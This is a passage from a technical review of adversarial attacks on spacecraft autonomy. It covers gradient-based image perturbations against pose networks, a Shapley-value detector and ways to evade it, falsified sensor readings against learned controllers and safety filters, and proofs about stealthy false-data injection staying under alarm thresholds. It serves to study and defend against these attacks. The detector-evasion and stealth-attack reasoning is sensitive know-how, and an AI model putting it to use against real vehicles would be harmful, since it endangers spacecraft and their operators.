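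On the remaining pictures, the average error was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in attitude. These errors may be misleadingly low. Each path has 2,500 pictures spread over about 50 metres, so neighbouring pictures are roughly 2 centimetres apart. If the researchers divided the pictures at random, almost every test picture had a near-copy in the training set. To help a later network cope with unfamiliar approaches, Khalil, Wang and Aouf left out frames taken close together in time (*Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations*, 2026).

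### The fast gradient sign method

Wang and colleagues altered the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to compute an adversarial perturbation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, stored as brightness values from 0 to 1, and x′ is the altered one. The loss L measures the error in the network's pose estimate, given its trained weights θ and the true pose y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each brightness value would make the estimate better or worse. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that makes the estimate worse.

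Small changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 744 by 480 pixels contains 1,071,360 brightness values. Suppose changing any one value by 0.01 shifts the estimated distance by a millionth of a metre. If all the changes shift the estimate in the same direction, it moves by more than a metre. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and move it by about a millimetre.

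The researchers tried six values of the strength ε, from 0.01 to 1. They plot the average pose errors in a bar chart and describe them only in general terms. On the simulated images, the errors grew with ε. The attitude error hardly changed at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but rose sharply above 0.3.

A simple guidance program then used the network's output to move the camera towards a point 10 metres from Jason-1, at up to 1 metre a second. The attack began at one of six distances and lasted for 5, 10, 15 or 20 frames, giving 24 combinations for each strength. An attack succeeded if the camera missed the point by more than 1 metre. The table also gives the accuracy of the detector described below.

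| Strength ε | Change in brightness, out of 255 levels | Approaches that missed, out of 24 | Detector accuracy, simulation | Detector accuracy, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 77 | 13 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 10 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

Longer attacks caused far more misses. Across all attack strengths, altering 5 frames caused a miss in 1 of 30 cases, while altering 20 frames caused a miss in 19 of 30.

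Surprisingly, a strength of 0.1 did much less harm than 0.05, possibly because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a larger step in the same direction may not keep changing the estimated pose in the same way. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because the paper gives only one outcome for each combination.

The guidance program was also easier to mislead than a real one. It used each estimated pose directly, without a state estimator to check it against the craft's expected motion. As printed, its rule calculates the camera's next position from the estimated position instead of the true one, so a false estimate could move the simulated camera several metres at once, whereas a real spacecraft would have to fire its thrusters and take time to move. Thummala and colleagues similarly criticize *Resilient machine learning in space systems*, another study of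 attacks on pose estimation, for not running its experiments inside simulated flight software.

### What the attacker needs

To use the formula, an attacker needs the network's weights, the current picture, and the true pose or a good estimate of it. The weights may be the easiest to get. Thummala and colleagues point out that engineers usually train a spacecraft's network on the ground and load it before launch, so an attacker could copy it from a ground computer.

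The attacker also has to change the picture after the camera takes it and before the network receives it. Malicious camera firmware or a hidden component on an open data bus could do this. But with much less effort, either might be able to send a false picture, and the bus component might be able to send a false pose. Thummala and colleagues expect attackers who can already issue commands on board to prefer direct manipulation to subtle attacks on a network.

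A subtle change could still help an attacker if operators look at the images. A change of 3 brightness levels out of 255 is very hard to see, and a change of 13 may be too on a textured surface. A change of 77 or 128 levels would be obvious to an operator, and simple software could probably catch it too. The practical threat in the table is therefore the attack at 0.05, or about 13 levels, which made 10 of the 24 approaches miss.

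### How the detector works

The detector uses Shapley values to examine how the network reached its estimate. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff fairly among players who contributed different amounts. Here the players are the features in the picture, and the payoff is the difference between the network's estimate and a reference value.

Suppose the reference distance is 30 metres. Adding feature A alone changes the estimate to 24 metres, adding B alone changes it to 28, and adding both changes it to 20. A contributes −6 metres if it is added first and −8 if it is added second, because it then takes the estimate from 28 to 20. Its Shapley value is the average, −7. By the same calculation, B's value is −3, and the two values add up to the full change of −10 metres.

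Wang and colleagues score the 1,000 numbers near the end of the network for each of nine outputs, which produces 9,000 Shapley values for each picture. Scoring the picture's brightness values, of which there are more than a million, would take too much computation. They use 1,000 training pictures to set the reference.

The published design suggests that each output is simply a weighted sum of those 1,000 numbers. If so, the Shapley value of each feature is

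φ = w(g − ḡ)

where g is the feature's value in this picture, ḡ is its average over the reference pictures and w is a fixed weight. If a feature normally equals 2.0 but equals 2.5 in this picture, and each unit adds 4 metres to the distance, its Shapley value is +2 metres. The detector would then be looking for unusual feature values, and a simpler statistical test on the same 1,000 numbers might work about as well. The paper does not compare the two.

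A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items, uses the Shapley values to classify an image as altered or unaltered. In the paper, the sequence is the nine sets of values from a single image. The detector does not use earlier images, so it cannot detect that Jason-1 appears to have jumped 5 metres since the previous one. Quadir, however, describes the network in the university's announcement as comparing successive images.

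The researchers trained the detector on 15,000 clean pictures and 15,000 altered ones, with 3,000 at each of the five strengths in the table. They tested it at the same strengths.

### What 99.21% and 96.29% measure

Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99.21% on three simulated approaches and 96.29% on photographs from their laboratory. Both figures match the average for the three weakest of the five attack strengths. Averaging over all five would raise them to 99.52% and 97.78%, so the published figures slightly understate the overall accuracy.

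The laboratory test used a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1. A robot arm moved a camera from 3.1 metres to 1.0 metre from the model, which represented distances from about 51 to 17 metres at full scale. The researchers replaced the background with black and altered the photographs digitally. These pictures had real camera noise and lighting, and a retrained pose network had an average error of about 1.43 metres on them.

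Accuracy here is the share of all frames that the detector judged correctly, so it combines missed attacks with false alarms. If the detector misjudged 0.79% of clean frames, it would raise about 28 false flags an hour at one frame a second, or about 134 at the laboratory figure of 3.71%. An approach at 0.25 metres a second would take 200 seconds and produce one or two false flags at the lower rate, or about seven at the higher one. Attacks are presumably rare, so almost every flag would be false.

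The results for each attack strength suggest that the true false-alarm rate was much lower. Attack strength does not affect unaltered frames, and at a strength of 0.5 the detector made no mistakes on simulated or laboratory pictures. Most of its mistakes at 0.01 were therefore probably missed attacks. Roughly 70% of frames in the laboratory test were altered, so the detector would have missed about 13% of the altered frames at 0.01.

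False alarms could still occur in flight. In the simulated test at 0.5, about 3,000 of the 7,500 frames were clean. Even if those frames were independent, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a rate of 0.1%, or three to four false flags an hour. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the evidence is weaker than 3,000 independent frames would provide. Requiring three flags in a row would remove isolated errors, but glare that causes one false flag will probably affect the next few frames as well.

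Unfamiliar scenes could be harder still. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), a summary of the same project, also covers a simulated Mars landing. In that simulation, a similar detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% when earlier attacks had taken the lander into situations absent from the detector's training. A real satellite may have torn insulation, a missing panel or harsh reflections that no training picture contained.

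The missed attacks at 0.01 seem harmless in the simulation, where none of the 24 approaches failed at that strength. That may not hold for real photographs, because Wang and colleagues found that weak attacks caused a larger position error on the laboratory pictures than on the simulated ones. They did not use the network to steer in the laboratory.

### Projected and painted patterns

An attacker without access to the image file would have to change the scene. ESA reports one laboratory test of this, in which researchers projected a calculated pattern onto the model of Jason-1. The detector's average correct detection rate fell to 80%. ESA suggests that the lighting, image resizing and the camera's processing may have changed the pattern. The summary gives no pose errors for this test, so it does not show how much harm the patterns could have done.

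A projector can reproduce only part of the digital attack, because it can only add light and the formula darkens some pixels. It also cannot brighten the empty space around the satellite. Power is less of an obstacle at close range. Changing a sunlit white surface by 5% of its brightness would take roughly 30 watts of visible light per square metre. It would be harder to keep a detailed pattern focused and aligned on a moving satellite while recalculating it for every camera frame.

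Paint or stickers would not need a projector, but a fixed pattern would have to work from many distances and angles. A detail that is one pixel wide in an image taken from 10 metres is only a sixth of a pixel wide from 60 metres, and blends into its surroundings. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes the same difficulty for patterns meant to deceive cameras that view vehicles from above. It also cites earlier work that found that differences between cameras strongly affect whether a printed pattern works. Space has no weather, but the change from sunlight to shadow is much harsher than on the ground.

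Apparently no one has published a test of the City St George's detector against an attacker who knows how it works. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and tries only to increase the pose error. A more capable attacker could search in many small steps for a change that shifts the estimated pose while keeping the Shapley values normal. Researchers have often defeated detectors on ordinary image-recognition networks this way. The nine outputs leave the attacker considerable freedom, because many combinations of the 1,000 feature values give the same pose. If a combination resembled one from a genuine picture taken at a different distance, the detector would have little to find.

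### Checks that do not depend on the picture

The detector's main limitation is with pictures that are genuine but outdated. Suppose malicious firmware replaces a picture taken at 20 metres with a genuine one taken at 40. The network estimates about 40 metres, which is correct for the picture it received, and the picture contains no alteration for the detector to flag. Detecting the wrong distance requires information from outside the picture.

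The predicted approach path is the easiest source of such information to obtain. If the pose network's average error is 0.49 metres and its errors are Gaussian and equal in every direction, the standard deviation is about 0.31 metres along each axis. A residual test, which compares each reading with the prediction, could be set to accept 99% of genuine readings. It would then reject a false shift of more than about 1 metre, if the prediction was accurate. With the laboratory error of 1.43 metres, the limit would be about 3 metres, which would still catch the sudden jump from 20 to 40 metres.

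Gradually falsified images could still shift the prediction, as the false velocities did in the previous section. If the images show an approach at 0.20 metres a second instead of the true 0.25, the estimated position could be wrong by nearly 5 metres after 100 seconds. Averaging the residuals helps less than it does with ordinary sensor noise, because the network tends to make similar errors on similar images.

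A lidar measures distance directly, and a pattern made for a camera should hardly affect the time a laser pulse takes to return. Khalil and colleagues review DeepLO, a system that estimates a spacecraft's relative motion from lidar data with a position error below 1% of the distance. At 30 metres that is less than 0.3 metres, so the lidar could easily reveal a 5-metre error in the camera's estimate. DeepLO also uses neural networks, however, and an attacker with access to the lidar data might be able to deceive them too.

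A simple laser rangefinder does not need the second network, but it checks only the distance to the target. When the target is 10 metres away, a sideways error of 1 metre changes the straight-line distance by only 5 centimetres. The rangefinder also cannot measure which way the target is facing. It would protect against a collision caused by a false distance, but not against a badly aligned docking.

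Thermal cameras detect heat radiated by the target. A projected pattern of visible light would barely show in a thermal image unless it warmed the surface, but paint might show because different coatings radiate heat differently. Khalil and colleagues describe ChiNet, a network that combines visible and thermal images to make its pose estimate more robust to shadows and glare. Altering the visible image could still shift that estimate, and ChiNet produces no second one to compare it with. To use the thermal camera as a check, the software would have to calculate a separate pose from the thermal images and compare the two estimates.

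*Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA* (Casasco, 2026) lists multispectral and event-based navigation alongside ordinary vision among ESA's interests. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures, which helps in extreme lighting. But it still responds to visible light, as an ordinary camera does, so a painted pattern could affect both.

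Geometry can provide a further check within a single picture. Khalil and colleagues' system uses a network only to locate known points on the target. Conventional software then finds the pose that best fits those points and discards any points that do not match. Eight points give 16 coordinates, ten more than the six unknowns require, and this surplus allows a consistency test, much as extra satellites allow a GNSS receiver to check its position. The test would probably catch an attack that misplaces two points, but an attack that moves all eight to fit a false pose would pass. Khalil and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as a reason to avoid a network that calculates the pose directly, but their work mainly concerns accuracy.

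No public experiment appears to have attacked a spacecraft's pose network and checked its estimate against a lidar or a separate thermal camera. The City St George's project also does not specify what the spacecraft should do after the detector flags an image. It could continue briefly on a predicted pose, as in the Kennedy docking simulation, or back away along a preplanned path. If one flag is enough to make it retreat, an attacker can stop the docking with a crude pattern that the detector is certain to notice. A lidar would also help here, because the spacecraft could use its distance measurements to continue to a safe holding point while operators examined the images.

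## Learned controllers that act directly on sensor readings

A learned controller turns sensor readings directly into commands, whereas the network that Wang and colleagues attacked only estimated a pose, and separate software decided how to move. Engineers usually train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a simulator scores the controller's actions and an algorithm adjusts the controller to raise the score. At least three learned controllers have flown since May 2025. None of the published accounts describes a test with deliberately falsified readings, so the evidence on attacks comes from simulations and drones.

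### Three flights

On 27 May 2025, a US Naval Research Laboratory controller flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 centimetres across that uses electric fans to move around inside the space station (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). On 30 October, a University of Würzburg controller turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*). A third controller flew on a satellite about the size of a shoebox (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*).

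| | Astrobee | InnoCube | Shoebox-sized satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Position and attitude errors, velocity, turning rate | 39 numbers, including attitude error, turning rate, wheel speeds and magnetic field | Telemetry on the satellite's state |
| Command | Force and torque | Torque for three reaction wheels, once a second | The next attitude to turn to |
| Supervision | Return to the standard controller if the position error is too large | Shutdown if a turning rate or wheel speed passes its limit | Safety guardrails, and a model that predicts poor performance |
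| False readings | None reported as deliberate | Accidental errors in wheel speed | Sensor faults not yet tested |

The Astrobee test came closest to showing how a learned controller behaves when its readings may be wrong. The robot completed most of its eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, but its first docking attempt failed. Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause, though they suspect that the robot's position estimate was wrong because of the station's movement. When the position error passed its threshold, the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

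The learned controller replaced only the step that calculates force and torque, so it and the standard controller relied on the same position estimate. A threshold on the position error can catch a sudden jump or a robot that fails to reach its target. But if the estimate had been steadily wrong by half a metre, either controller could have flown the robot to the wrong place with a reported error of zero.

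InnoCube had a similar weakness. It has no star tracker, and its Sun and magnetic measurements did not give an accurate enough attitude, so the software calculated it by adding up gyroscope readings. The learned controller settled within 1 degree of its target on every axis, while the satellite's ordinary controller needed a tolerance of 1.8 to 2 degrees to count as settled every time. But these errors were measured with the same gyroscope that the controllers used. With a steady false reading of 0.1 degrees a second, the controller would have turned the satellite at that rate in the opposite direction. After two minutes it would have been 12 degrees off target with a recorded error near zero, much as happened to Hitomi.

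Djebko and colleagues supervised the controller with software they call a Safety Cage, which compared telemetry with preset limits and would switch the controller off if a value exceeded its limit. It never had to intervene. It relied on the gyroscope to enforce a turning-rate limit of 20 degrees a second, so a false reading of zero could have hidden a spin. The limits on wheel speed gave some protection independent of the gyroscope. Starting from rest, a wheel held to 1,500 revolutions per minute could spin the satellite at only about 12 degrees a second around either of its two slower axes.

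In one test, a reported wheel speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute while the measured attitude stayed the same. A real jump of that size would have changed the satellite's turning rate by about 6 degrees a second, so Djebko and colleagues could identify the reported jump as a measurement error. The learned controller coped with this kind of spike and with wheels that did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds. These results are encouraging evidence that the controller can handle faults, but they don't show whether it could handle a deliberate attack.

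The controller that Hobbs and colleagues describe had to point a sensor in a set direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Their monitoring model, BetterNet, uses the numbers inside the controller's neural network to predict whether the controller will meet its requirements. On the flight data, the predicted outcome began to worsen at about 900 seconds. At 1,250 seconds, the satellite avoided the Sun by turning too far from its target. BetterNet had therefore given nearly six minutes' warning of a real conflict between the two requirements. A false Sun direction that resembled an ordinary one would probably produce ordinary numbers inside the network, so BetterNet would not detect it.

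Some flights combine a learned component with an ordinary controller. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to find the Moon in thermal images, then passed the Moon's position through a Kalman filter to the satellite's normal attitude control. In early runs, the satellite swung past the Moon because the software was using old images from a four-frame queue and a mistaken setting made the satellite turn twice as far as it should have. The team stopped most of the swinging by shortening the queue, taking images more often and making smaller corrections. An attacker could exploit the same sensitivity by deliberately delaying images.

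### From observation to action

A reinforcement-learning controller uses a function called a policy to convert an observation, the list of numbers it receives, into an action:

a = π(o)

InnoCube's policy is a small neural network with about 11,000 trained parameters. It passes the 39 numbers through three layers of 64 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A final layer outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which the software scales to wheel torques.

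Training set those numbers in a simulator, which gave a high score for reaching the target, a lower one for getting closer, and penalties for moving away, turning too fast or changing the torque abruptly. The last stage of training covered a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight. Engineers then froze the network, so it always gives the same action for the same observation.

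*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) describes an observation as

o = s + α

where s is the true state and α is the error. Normally α is sensor noise, but an attacker who can alter the readings can choose it. The policy then selects an action for s + α, while the spacecraft responds from its true state s.

Some false observations also fall outside the range of the policy's training. InnoCube's network receives most of its measurements for both the current and the previous second, which lets it infer how the satellite is moving. The satellite's torque limit means that its turning rate around either slower axis can change by only about 0.8 degrees per second in one second. A false jump of 10 degrees per second would therefore give the network two consecutive states that no real manoeuvre could produce. Neural networks are usually much less reliable outside the range of their training examples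 than within it. This network's training does not determine how it would respond to such a jump, and it might command full torque.

An ordinary controller can also respond too strongly to a false reading. InnoCube's controller multiplies the turning rate by a fixed number, so a false rate of 10 degrees a second would make it command more torque than the wheels can supply. But engineers can calculate that response in advance for any false reading. With a neural network, they have to test many combinations of readings, and the response may change sharply between two tested combinations.

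Attackers can also stay within the range of ordinary readings. As with altered images, they can calculate which small changes to the inputs would move the output furthest. A policy with 39 inputs gives them fewer values to change than a picture with a million brightness values. If each input, on a scale from −1 to 1, changes by 0.01 and the output responds equally to each, the output moves by at most 0.39, about a fifth of its full range. However, an attacker who controls one sensor may be able to change many inputs. InnoCube's gyroscope supplies the turning rate and the calculated attitude, which account for 14 of the 39 inputs.

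### Tests with false observations

Most experiments on this problem use games or standard simulated robots. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that false observations can lead a policy to take harmful actions, and that attacks aimed at a chosen result are much stronger than attacks with no chosen result. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks designed for one learning algorithm often work on policies trained with another. It also describes a comparison in which a constant attack did more damage than one designed frame by frame. A constant attack would suit an attacker who can add a fixed error but cannot recalculate it continuously.

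Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested a defence against four kinds of attack in simulated control tasks. Their software detects suspicious observations and cleans them before the policy uses them. It performed about as well as training the policy on attacks, but does not require such training. A spacecraft could use this approach, although a stealthy attack might still get past the detector.

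Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, trained the state estimator instead of the controller. In their simulations, the estimator worked very well as long as the errors the attacker introduced stayed within limits. That condition is reasonable when other software has already removed large errors, but much less so when the attacker controls the whole data stream.

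The closest spacecraft test involved a constant error, not an attack. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) simulated a satellite with attitude misalignments of 15, 18 and 21 degrees that were not given to its control policy, and reports that the policy learned to infer the misalignment during the task. This is possible if the misalignment changes how the satellite appears to respond to its own torques. An attacker could instead shift every reported attitude relative to the stars while leaving the apparent response to torque unchanged. The policy would then need an independent attitude measurement to detect the error.

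*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) describes simulated tests with random noise, followed by tests on representative flight hardware. Random noise is a weaker test than a spoofing attack because its errors tend to cancel out. According to the paper, reinforcement learning does not guarantee a stable controller.

### Why an ordinary safety filter can fail

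Engineers often place protective software between a learned controller and the spacecraft. InnoCube and Astrobee used switches that turned the learned controller off when a value passed its limit. InnoCube could safely do nothing after a shutdown because its solar panels produce enough power even when it tumbles, but a spacecraft close to a station may not have that option.

A safety filter lets the controller keep working but changes any command that would take the craft out of a safe region. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter interferes least when it can act on low-level commands such as torque, instead of on the next attitude or position to aim for. One common rule is

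h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h(t)

where h is the margin that remains before the edge of the safe region and γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.05, a command can use up at most 5% of the remaining margin in one step. The craft therefore slows as it approaches the edge and never crosses it. When the controller requests too much, the filter chooses the closest command that satisfies the rule.

The filter has to calculate h from sensor readings. If it uses the same false position as the controller, it may approve a command it should block. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with drones. They had a drone with an active, ordinary safety filter fly around a square close to a boundary, then falsified one position reading in software.

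| False position reading | Simulated drone, boundary at 6 m | Real drone, boundary at 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at one value | Crossed the boundary | Crossed the boundary |
| Reduced to a fifth (simulated) or a quarter (real) | Crossed the boundary | Crossed the boundary |
| Shifted by a fixed distance | Stayed inside with a 0.5 m shift | Crossed the boundary with a 1.5 m shift |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |

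In the simulated test with the reduced reading, a drone at the 6-metre boundary would appear to be only 1.2 metres from the centre. A filter relying on that value would calculate that the drone still had 4.8 metres of room. The drone's controller was ordinary, but the same failure would occur with a learned controller because the filter checks commands regardless of how the controller produced them.

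### The secure safety filter

Tan and colleagues then replaced the ordinary filter with one that does not assume any particular reading is true. It received eight readings, two copies each of the position and velocity in two directions. The designers assumed an attacker could falsify one of the eight.

The filter leaves out each reading in turn. For each remaining set of seven, it checks whether any movement of the drone could explain the recent readings to within ordinary sensor noise. If so, it keeps the resulting position and velocity as a plausible state. It then selects the command closest to the controller's request that would be safe in every plausible state.

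This filter brought the drone back inside the boundary after an attack pushed it out, both in simulation and in the hardware tests. When the position reading was stuck or reduced, the drone returned to its normal route, probably because such readings stop matching the measured velocity once the drone moves, so the filter can rule them out.

A shifted position still changes at the right speed, which makes it harder to rule out. If the true position is 1.5 metres from the centre and the false one is 3 metres from it, the filter must allow for both. With a boundary at 3 metres, the filter would have to stop the drone at 1.5 metres on that side, well short of its intended turn at 2.8 metres. This probably explains why Tan and colleagues saw the real drone fly more cautiously on one side during the shift attack.

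The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more sensors than the designers assumed, the noise in the other sensors stays within a known limit, and those sensors provide enough information about the drone's movement. It also assumes a simple linear model of that movement. Most importantly, at least one command must always be safe for every plausible state, which Tan and colleagues admit is generally hard to verify. If their filter found no such command, it sent a hover command.

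Detection was also easier in the hardware test than it would be in a real attack, because the two sets of readings were exact copies from the same flight computer until the software falsified one. Two independent sets would differ slightly even without an attack, so the filter would need wider margins.

### Two range sensors that disagree

Suppose a spacecraft approaches a station and must stop 2 metres away to wait for permission to dock. One range sensor reads 10 metres and the other reads 14. The difference is much larger than their noise, so the software detects the conflict, but as with two star trackers, it cannot determine which reading is false.

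With the rule above and γ at 0.05 per second, the permitted speed is 5% of the remaining margin per second. At 10 metres, the margin is 8 metres, which allows 0.4 metres per second. At 14 metres, the margin is 12 metres, which allows 0.6 metres per second. The table shows what happens if the 4-metre difference remains constant.

| Distance used | Speed allowed now | If the true distance is 10 m | If the true distance is 14 m |
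|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reading | 0.4 m/s | Stops 2 m away, as planned | Stops 6 m away |
| Average | 0.5 m/s | Drifts slowly into the station | Stops 4 m away |
| Longer reading | 0.6 m/s | Hits the station at 0.1 m/s | Stops 2 m away, as planned |

A secure filter uses the shorter reading because it is safe whichever reading is correct, but the spacecraft may then stop 4 metres too early. At that point the readings are 2 and 6 metres, and the software still cannot determine which is correct. The spacecraft has to abandon the approach unless another measurement shows which reading is right.

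Tan and colleagues do not measure how often this would happen, but a simple calculation shows the trade-off. It assumes that each range sensor has a 1% chance per approach of a large, constant error, that errors are independent, and that half of them make the distance look too long.

| Method | Collisions | Needless aborts |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Two sensors, shorter reading | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100 |
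| Three sensors, middle reading | About 1 in 13,000 | About 1 in 13,000 |

Adding a second sensor makes a collision 200 times less likely but doubles the number of needless aborts. This is worthwhile if an abort causes only an hour's delay, but less attractive if each approach uses a lot of propellant, as in the simulated Gateway docking, which took about 100 kilograms. A third sensor nearly eliminates needless aborts but results in somewhat more collisions than the two-sensor method.

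These figures apply only to independent faults. An attacker who controls one of two range sensors can make it read too short on every approach and prevent the spacecraft from ever docking. If the spacecraft uses the middle reading of three sensors, the attacker has to control two of them to do this.

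## When every sensor is compromised

An attacker who compromises two of three range sensors can choose the middle reading, and compromising the third gives the attacker control of every distance measurement the spacecraft makes. Control theorists have proved how many compromised sensors a simplified system can tolerate, and the spacecraft figures below are calculated from those proofs. No one appears to have tested these limits in orbit.

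### How many compromised sensors the software can handle

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study systems without noise. With known commands included, their equations are

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + a(k)

Here x is the state at step k, such as attitude and turning rate, u is the command, and y lists the readings of p sensors. The attacker adds an error a of any size to the readings of up to q sensors. The matrices A, B and C describe how the spacecraft moves and what its sensors measure. The software is given all three matrices, but not which sensors the attacker controls.

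The software can always detect false readings from q of its p sensors if any p − q sensors are enough to determine the state. It can always recover the true state if any p − 2q sensors are enough. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) and *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) give equivalent conditions. Determining the state may require several readings over time, such as two position readings to calculate a velocity.

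To prove detection, suppose that all p readings fit some state. The p − q uncompromised sensors determine the state by themselves, so it must be the true one, and the compromised sensors must be reporting true values too. Therefore, if any value is false, no state fits all the readings.

For correction, suppose two states could each explain the readings if at most q of the p sensors were false. At most 2q sensors are false under one explanation or the other, so both states fit the readings from at least p − 2q sensors. Those readings are enough to determine the state, so the two states are the same.

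Correction is impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors, because the remaining sensors are not a majority. The table applies this rule to three star trackers, each of which can determine the attitude alone. The satellite's true attitude is fixed at 10 degrees, but the compromised trackers report that it has been turning at 0.02 degrees a second for 100 seconds.

| Compromised trackers | Reported attitudes | Conflict between readings | Result of a majority vote |
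|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10°, 10° and 12° | Yes | 10°, correct |
| Two | 10°, 12° and 12° | Yes | 12°, false |
| Three | 12°, 12° and 12° | No | 12°, false |

With two compromised trackers, the software can still detect that something is wrong, but the explanation that assumes the fewest compromised sensors is incorrect.

A satellite with different kinds of sensors may tolerate fewer compromised sensors than the total number suggests. Suppose it has one star tracker, one sun sensor and one magnetometer. A turn about the line to the Sun does not change the sun sensor's reading, so only the other two sensors can reveal it. The satellite can detect any one compromised sensor but cannot always correct it. An attacker who controls both the star tracker and the magnetometer can fake a turn about that line without making any sensor readings conflict.

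*Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) summarises this with a "security index", the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must falsify to escape detection. The index is two for this satellite. A second star tracker would raise it to three, and the satellite could then correct for any one compromised sensor. Adding a gyroscope would not raise it, because a fixed error in attitude does not change the turning rate that a gyroscope measures.

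Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this form can correct the largest possible number of false sensors, just under half. Here "almost all" refers to systems whose matrices can contain any numbers. A spacecraft's matrices contain exact zeros wherever a sensor cannot measure a particular movement, so its designers cannot rely on this result.

Finding the compromised sensors can also take a lot of computation. If six of 20 sensors might be false, there are 38,760 possible sets of six. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For three star trackers measuring one angle at one moment, this gives the median reading. The faster method can fail where a full search would succeed, but most satellites have few enough sensors for a full search.

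### Why no test can detect a consistent false motion

Suppose the attacker controls every sensor and invents a false movement d that follows the spacecraft's own equation of motion without any commands:

d(k+1) = Ad(k), with a(k) = Cd(k)

The sensors then report y(k) = C[x(k) + d(k)]. Adding the equation for d to the equation for x gives

x(k+1) + d(k+1) = A[x(k) + d(k)] + Bu(k)

An uncompromised spacecraft would produce these same readings if its state were x + d and it received the same commands. Every onboard test uses only readings and commands, so a test that raised an alarm about the compromised spacecraft would also raise one about the uncompromised spacecraft. Pasqualetti and colleagues state the general rule that attackers escape detection exactly when normal operation could have produced the same readings.

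The three trackers in the last row of the table do this. If the controller tries to stop the reported turn, it will make the satellite turn the other way, as happened to Hitomi.

The proof assumes that the false motion was present from the start. If an attacker introduced it later, the software would detect the first change in noiseless readings, but noise can hide a small enough change. For example, a false turn of 0.001 degrees a second changes the reported attitude by 3.6 arcseconds in the first second, less than half the noise of an 8-arcsecond tracker.

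Real attitude motion is also not linear, so adding a false motion in this way is only approximately correct for most large errors. Removing sensors and checking what the others can determine also works as an approach for nonlinear systems, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) provides that extension. An attacker who controls every sensor can still deceive the spacecraft despite the nonlinearity, by simulating a complete false flight. The fixed shift relative to the stars described in the previous section needs no simulation, because the reaction wheels turn the satellite the same way whichever direction it faces.

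### How far an error can grow within the noise

With noisy sensors, the readings fit a small range of states instead of one exact state, as Tan and colleagues allow for in their safety filter. A stealthy attacker stays within that range. In a Kalman filter with a steady gain, the false part of the estimate follows

Δ(k+1) = AΔ(k) + Kρ(k+1)

Here Δ is the error the attacker has caused in the estimate, K is the gain and ρ is the false part of the residual. The threshold limits ρ, but the limit on Δ also depends on A.

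Suppose K is 0.1 and the attacker keeps the residual ρ at 0.01 degrees. A satellite's attitude error does not disappear by itself, so Δ grows by 0.001 degrees every second and reaches 3.6 degrees after an hour, while the residual stays the same size. If half of any existing error disappeared by itself every second, Δ would settle at 0.002 degrees.

The attack is more dangerous against systems that amplify errors by themselves. In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) study an attacker who tries to destabilise such a system with readings designed to fool its failure detector. Pasqualetti and colleagues explain that this attack hides the unstable movement from the sensors.

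An uncompromised sensor limits the error for as long as the software uses it. Suppose two of three trackers report an attitude that is wrong by 0.03 degrees, and the filter weights all three equally. The estimate moves 0.02 degrees from the truth, so the average residual is 0.02 degrees for the uncompromised tracker and 0.01 degrees for the compromised ones. A filter that rejects the tracker with the largest residual will therefore reject the uncompromised one, which removes the limit on the error.

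If all three trackers are compromised, averaging the residuals can slow the attack but cannot stop it. Suppose honest residuals have a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, K is again 0.1, and the software averages all residuals since the attack began, raising an alarm if the average is more than three of its own standard deviations from zero. An attacker who keeps the average near two standard deviations will usually avoid the alarm, and can cause an error of 0.12 degrees in an hour or about 0.6 degrees in a day.

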